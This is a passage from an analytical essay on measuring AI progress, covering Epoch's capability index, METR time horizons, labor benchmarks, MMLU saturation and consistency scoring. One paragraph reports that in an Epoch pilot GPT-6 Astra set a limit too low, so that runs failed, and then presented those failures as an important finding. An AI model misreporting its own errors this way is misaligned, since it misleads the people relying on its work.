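The estimates are compatible given their uncertainty. Epoch's 90% intervals for the bent line are 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it, so the later figures of 6 and 14 each fall within the corresponding interval. The date of the bend is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Describing the change by model type is probably more useful, because it links the change to something developers did. It also partly supports Marcus. GPT-4.5, formerly called Orion, scored 137.6, compared with 142.7 for o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The older approach was still producing gains, but less than half as fast as the new one.

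### Whether the speed-up is real

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better on both. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, compared with 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line. Epoch also resampled the record-setting models at random 2,000 times. AIC favoured the bent line in nine out of ten resamples, and BIC in roughly four out of five. For only 17 data points, that is moderately good evidence, though the comparison didn't include a smooth curve that gradually gets steeper.

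Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts badly. They used four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index built from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

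Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best overall. Several other steepening curves fit nearly as well, so the exact shape of the speed-up is uncertain. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that setting in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone undetected.

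The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct results. Epoch warns that models may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The size of the speed-up also depends on the choice of ability scale, but every measure in the study rose, and the finding that models kept improving holds whichever scale is used.

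### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no later model has led for nearly as long, and that o1 came second with a little over three months on top. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the typical leader stayed on top for seven weeks.

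The index supports Marcus's account of a slowdown. It is designed to detect growth even after models reach the ceiling of individual tests, yet it rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. That gain of 1.4 points in 13 months is a tenth of the yearly gain that came with reasoning models. So MMLU looked flat in that period partly because the best public models weren't getting much better. Epoch estimates that progress sped up on 8 April 2024, within days of Marcus's essay, so he seems to have described the slowdown accurately just as it was ending.

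But the index probably exaggerates the pause. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version of the same model scored only 121.9. If the original's true score was close to that, GPT-4 Turbo gained nearly six points, which is the normal rate for non-reasoning models. A small change in scores could also have shortened GPT-4's lead. Epoch scores an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo at 126.0, 0.2 points short of taking first place before Claude 3 Opus did.

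A record can also stand for a long time because one company is far ahead, even if the rest of the field is improving. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, a gain of seven points during months when the record hardly moved. Other laboratories were catching up to OpenAI, which a chart of the best score doesn't show.

Progress may also have been fast before the pause. In Epoch's extended data, the best score rose from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 fifteen months later, or about 13 points a year. If those figures are right, the speed-up of 2024 was partly a return to an earlier pace. This is only a possibility, because the scores from before 2023 rest on few benchmarks and have intervals of up to about 30 points. Epoch reports that leaving out those early scores doesn't substantially change its conclusion.

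### Task length and where it runs out

METR's measure avoids percentages. Its researchers give software and research tasks to skilled people and record how long they take, then give the same tasks to models. For each model they fit a logistic curve to the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon has no upper bound in principle, and each doubling adds the same amount on the logarithmic scale.

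By this measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. In both steps, the horizon doubled roughly every six months on average. But growth in the second step was very uneven. The horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo 13 months later, then to 137 minutes for GPT-5 after another 16 months. Nearly all of the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came after Marcus wrote.

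Some of that surge may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through most of this easier range during 2024, so METR's figures probably overstate that year's progress compared with later years, which also makes them weaker evidence for the ECI's speed-up.

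The measure also has a practical ceiling, set by the longest tasks in the collection. Suppose these take a person eight hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon must be longer than eight hours, but how much longer depends on how steeply its success rate falls on longer tasks, which no one has tried. The formula gives 32 hours with $\beta = 0.7$ and 55 hours with $\beta = 0.5$.

This was already a problem in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons were then between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Since the topics are public, a developer could also raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. In November 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end, as one would expect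 when few tasks are hard enough for the model to fail.

METR has since enlarged its task collection and re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, and most of the results stayed within the old intervals (METR, 2026). In November 2026 it published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months. The models remain worse than people at open-ended work that requires judgement.

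The lengths also vary greatly by type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, though both were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Many of these figures are extrapolated beyond the task lengths the researchers could test. The study found no field where growth had clearly fallen below an exponential trend.

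### Paid projects and office tasks

A small experiment by METR suggests that newer models are more useful for work, not just better at tests. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. The Fable group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. METR assigned the models at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from who chose which model. But this was a pilot with a single task, of a kind that recent models are best at.

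The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, each with the work that a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

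Across the 240 projects, acceptable results rose from 6 to about 38, far more than chance could produce. Some of the rise comes from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety says it strengthened between its rounds of testing. The score also counts only finished work that meets the professional's standard. Quality could improve gradually on many projects while the score stayed low until they began to pass, so the sixfold rise doesn't mean that models became six times better.

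Epoch has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, grading the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test.

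*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the staff standard on any task either. This result concerns how good models are now, not how much they have improved, so it doesn't contradict the evidence of growth. It also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks, because a collection that drops each task once a model masters it will always consist of tasks that models fail. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

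In the November results, Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks, although the two models are roughly tied on the ECI. A ceiling on the index can't explain the difference, because the ECI has no maximum score. The benchmarks behind the index may include too little of this kind of work, or a few tasks may account for much of the gap, since the October version of the study had only 11.

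## Whether the later gains are in what the old tests measured

Later models clearly improved at software tasks, hard science questions and paid projects, but a benchmark hides growth only if the growth is in the ability it measures. If MMLU measures recall of facts, and later models got better at reasoning instead, its flat score was accurate, and a higher ceiling would not have shown the improvement.

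### Two models that both score 92%

Suppose two models both score 92% on MMLU. Over the next year, one doubles the number of facts it knows and the other learns to plan long projects, but both still score 92%. The first model's gain doesn't show because its new facts are more obscure than any that MMLU covers. A harder exam of the same kind would reveal that gain, but however hard it was, it wouldn't reveal that the second model can now plan.

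If a test doesn't measure an ability, it will miss differences in that ability even when scores are well below the ceiling, as with the vision models that tied at 75% on ImageNet. Had the two models been scoring 60%, the first model's new facts would have raised its score, but the second model's planning would not have.

Real abilities overlap more than this. Planning, for example, helps with the physics questions in MMLU that take several steps. MMLU was built to test studied knowledge, but developers often reported it as a sign of general capability. Someone who read it that way in 2024 would have missed a lot of progress, though much of that progress was outside the test's original purpose.

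### How much reasoning MMLU needs

If a test depends on reasoning, models should do better when they write out their working before answering. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares models' results with and without written working on MMLU and its harder successor.

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | Change with written reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | Change with written reasoning |
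|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | +1.5 | 53.5% | +19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | −0.2 | 48.4% | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | +1.4 | 47.5% | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | −3.9 | 31.5% | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | −3.6 | 27.0% | +6.7 |

The MMLU-Pro paper concludes that MMLU is "mostly knowledge-driven". MMLU's ceiling accounts for part of the contrast between the two tests. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its gain on MMLU-Pro was 13 times its gain on MMLU in percentage points, but only about four times on the logistic scale, if MMLU's ceiling is 95.2%. The two weakest models are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because they had about 30 points of room on MMLU. Writing out their reasoning still lowered their accuracy on MMLU, while it raised their accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

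Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models in *To CoT or not to CoT?* and found that up to 95% of the total gain from written reasoning on MMLU came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, so its larger gains probably come mostly from containing more calculation.

The other questions can still require reasoning. Deciding whether an injured trespasser can recover damages takes some, but models may do it about as well without writing it down. Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to reason. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which could help on a wider range of questions.

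MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU and has a different mix of subjects. To build it, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped every question that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 57% of the history questions and 55% of the psychology questions, but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added science and mathematics problems from other sources. A model can therefore improve its score on MMLU-Pro by getting better at calculation, without gaining any of the knowledge that most of MMLU tests.

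The scores by subject suggest that this happened between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, whose MMLU scores differ by half a point when the models answer directly.

| MMLU-Pro subject | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 35.9% | 55.0% | 19.1 |
| Physics | 61.0% | 74.7% | 13.7 |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 76.1% | 13.3 |
| History | 67.7% | 70.1% | 2.4 |
| Psychology | 78.3% | 79.2% | 0.9 |
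| Law | 51.2% | 51.0% | −0.2 |

Overall, GPT-4o gained nine points. In the three subjects that depend mainly on knowledge, the changes are small enough to be due to chance, even though both models had a lot of room to improve. This is clearest in law, where both scored about 51%. For this pair, MMLU's flat score fairly reflected the lack of clear growth in knowledge, and the growth was in calculation, which MMLU tests much less. One pair of models from early 2024 can't show whether the same holds for the larger gains that followed.

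### Whether MMLU measures one ability or two

Paquin and Jain tested whether MMLU's science questions measure the same ability as the rest. They used the test designers' division into 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 others. With a statistical model, they estimated two abilities for each of the 1,000 language models, one for each group of questions. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, where 1 would mean that they are interchangeable.

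The two abilities share about 93% of their variance, which is very high, and for 83.5% of the models they are within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. You can therefore predict fairly accurately how well one of these models does on physics from how well it does on history and law. For most purposes, this supports treating MMLU as a test of one ability.

Paquin and Jain instead stress the separation, because the correlation is reliably below 1 and a model with two abilities predicts held-out answers better than a model with one. Both points are correct, but they had about 14 million answers, enough to detect even a tiny difference between two abilities. Neither point shows that the difference is large enough to matter.

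They also argue, on weaker evidence, that MMLU mainly measures retrieval of facts. They scored each question on nine features of its text, such as sentence structure and the density of names, and checked whether these predict difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects. Only the density of names did so under their strictest test. The nine features explain about 7% of the variation in difficulty among STEM questions and 4% among the others. This suggests that questions are hard for somewhat different reasons in the two groups, but it doesn't show which ability a model uses to answer them.

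Models' overall MMLU ranks follow their non-STEM accuracy more closely than their STEM accuracy. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement with the overall ranking is 0.989 for non-STEM accuracy and 0.963 for STEM accuracy. Much of the gap arises because 78% of the questions are non-STEM. When Paquin and Jain cut the non-STEM group to the size of the STEM group, its agreement fell to 0.976, which halved the gap.

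Picking the 50 best models by overall score would miss 22% of the 50 best at STEM. But random blocks of 19 subjects gave an equally large mismatch, so this is no evidence that STEM is special. Paquin and Jain accept this and present the figure as a practical drawback of relying on one score.

Their sample limits what we can infer from the correlation about current models. It comes from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, including old families such as Pythia and Falcon, and has no closed frontier models. The models range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters. This range raises the correlation because the large models are better than the tiny ones at everything. Suppose that among frontier models the shared part of ability varied only a quarter as much, while the parts specific to STEM and non-STEM varied as much as before. The correlation would drop from 0.965 to 0.63.

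The top models in the sample show some sign of this. The two abilities were nearly equal in most models, but models tuned for reasoning tended to be better at STEM, by 0.88 standard deviations in the case of Qwen2-72B. Developers have since trained much harder on mathematics and code, so the gap between the two abilities may have grown.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

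Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. One such sum accounted for about half of the variation across a wide set of benchmarks, and every benchmark had a positive weight. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a narrower set of five tests (MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and a programming test) and found that one such sum accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 models.

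MMLU had the largest weight in that component by a small margin. While its scores still had room to rise, it tracked the other tests about as well as any single test could. This is the best reply to the objection that MMLU was the wrong target. If models that improved at mathematics, programming and science had usually improved on MMLU too, later gains on those tests could well be gains in the same underlying ability.

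But scores on different tests can rise together even if the tests measure different things, just as a child's height and vocabulary both grow with age. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates correlations between benchmarks for this reason. When Krakauer removed the steady upward trend over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained, at least for models released between 2023 and early 2025.

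On four of the five tests, Krakauer also measured the common factor within shorter periods. It explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that a single factor was splitting into "depth of search", which reasoning models are good at, and "breadth of recall", which MMLU tests. That split would fit the wrong-target objection well, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. Random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variation on average, so we can infer little from 64%.

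A second argument in the same paper has a similar weakness. After subtracting the common factor from the five tests, Krakauer found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But when five tests have nearly equal weights, the remainders must sum to roughly zero, so their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

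Epoch AI also found a weak second component. Models that score high on it are good at using computers and completing office tasks, but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic says it works on.

The essay offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on software work didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

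How much MMLU hid depends on which world is closer to the truth. In a deep world, gains on harder tests are growth in the ability behind MMLU scores, which the ceiling concealed. In a contingent world, MMLU concealed only gains in exam knowledge, and progress in software is weak evidence of those gains. GPT-4o's large gains in mathematics and lack of gains in law fit the contingent world better. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle the question because it assumes a single ability.

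### Mistakes that a saturated score conceals

A saturated benchmark can also make models look better than they are. Once scores reach about 95%, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on wrong answer keys and move on to harder tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked whether wrong answer keys explained the errors on 15 older benchmarks, including MMLU's 270 high-school mathematics questions.

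To build "platinum" versions of existing benchmarks, researchers gave each question to several leading models, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, so a score of 100% should be possible. The method would miss a wrong answer key if every model gave the same wrong answer.

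Faults in the benchmark itself accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of harder word problems for schoolchildren. On the MMLU questions they accounted for only 5%, so almost all the errors there were real mathematical mistakes by the models.

The models also differed greatly on the 268 MMLU questions that remained. GPT-4o's November 2024 version missed 20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October version missed 21, but the reasoning model o1 missed one. MMLU does test this skill, but the improvement barely affected the overall score because high-school mathematics makes up less than 2% of the questions. Making 19 fewer errors adds about 0.14 points. An average over 57 subjects can hide growth in one of them even when scores are not near a ceiling and the test measures the right skill. Developers could reveal that growth just by reporting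 each subject separately.

The same result gives a rough idea of how much reasoning contributed to later scores. Accuracy on these questions rose by about seven points from GPT-4o to o1. A gain of that size in all 19 STEM subjects would raise MMLU-Redux, which weights subjects equally, by 2.4 points. That is a little under half of the five or six points the best models gained on it between 2024 and 2026. The rest would have to come from larger gains in other STEM subjects, better knowledge elsewhere, or leaked questions.

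No model was perfect on all 15 benchmarks, though some of the questions are very easy. One describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

Some errors followed a pattern. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that 4,422 pupils need exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to a user whose questions fit such a pattern.

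### Sixteen right answers in a row

A newer benchmark from Google tests repeated success directly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model tries every prompt six times, without tools. The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four variants four times. If $c_j$ of the six tries on variant $j$ were correct, the score for a family is

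$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A single mistake in the 24 tries cuts a family's score from 1 to one third, and three mistakes on the same variant cut it to zero. The table shows five of the 18 models, and its middle columns cover four tries at one prompt.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
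| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that models can do almost all of these tasks but don't do them consistently. That is true of the weaker models. Flash-Lite solves 84% of the prompts at least once in four tries but only 53% every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra the two figures are nearly equal, so most of its failures are on prompts it gets wrong every time. The headline comparison hides this because it counts a model as capable of a whole family if it gets one answer in 16 right. A model that always solves three variants in a family and always fails the fourth therefore looks inconsistent, even though the problem is that it can't solve the fourth.

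The scores are also weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a panel of five, later seven, had failed it. The tasks aren't trivial for people either. Four people tried the first prompt of each family once, without tools, and were not asked for 16 answers in a row. The researchers dropped families that fewer than three of them solved. On the prompts that remained, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

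About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for 16 right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on vision tasks. MMLU has no images, so no version of it could have exposed this weakness. ImageNet has images, and GPT-5.4 does poorly on it, but it tests naming objects rather than counting them.

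Requiring repeated success makes differences near the ceiling easier to see. GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by one point on a single try and by nine points when all 16 tries must succeed, a gap slightly larger than chance would explain. Researchers could score MMLU the same way by grouping its questions and asking each one several times. They would have to correct the answer key first, because one wrong answer in the key would make a model that answers correctly fail the whole group every time.
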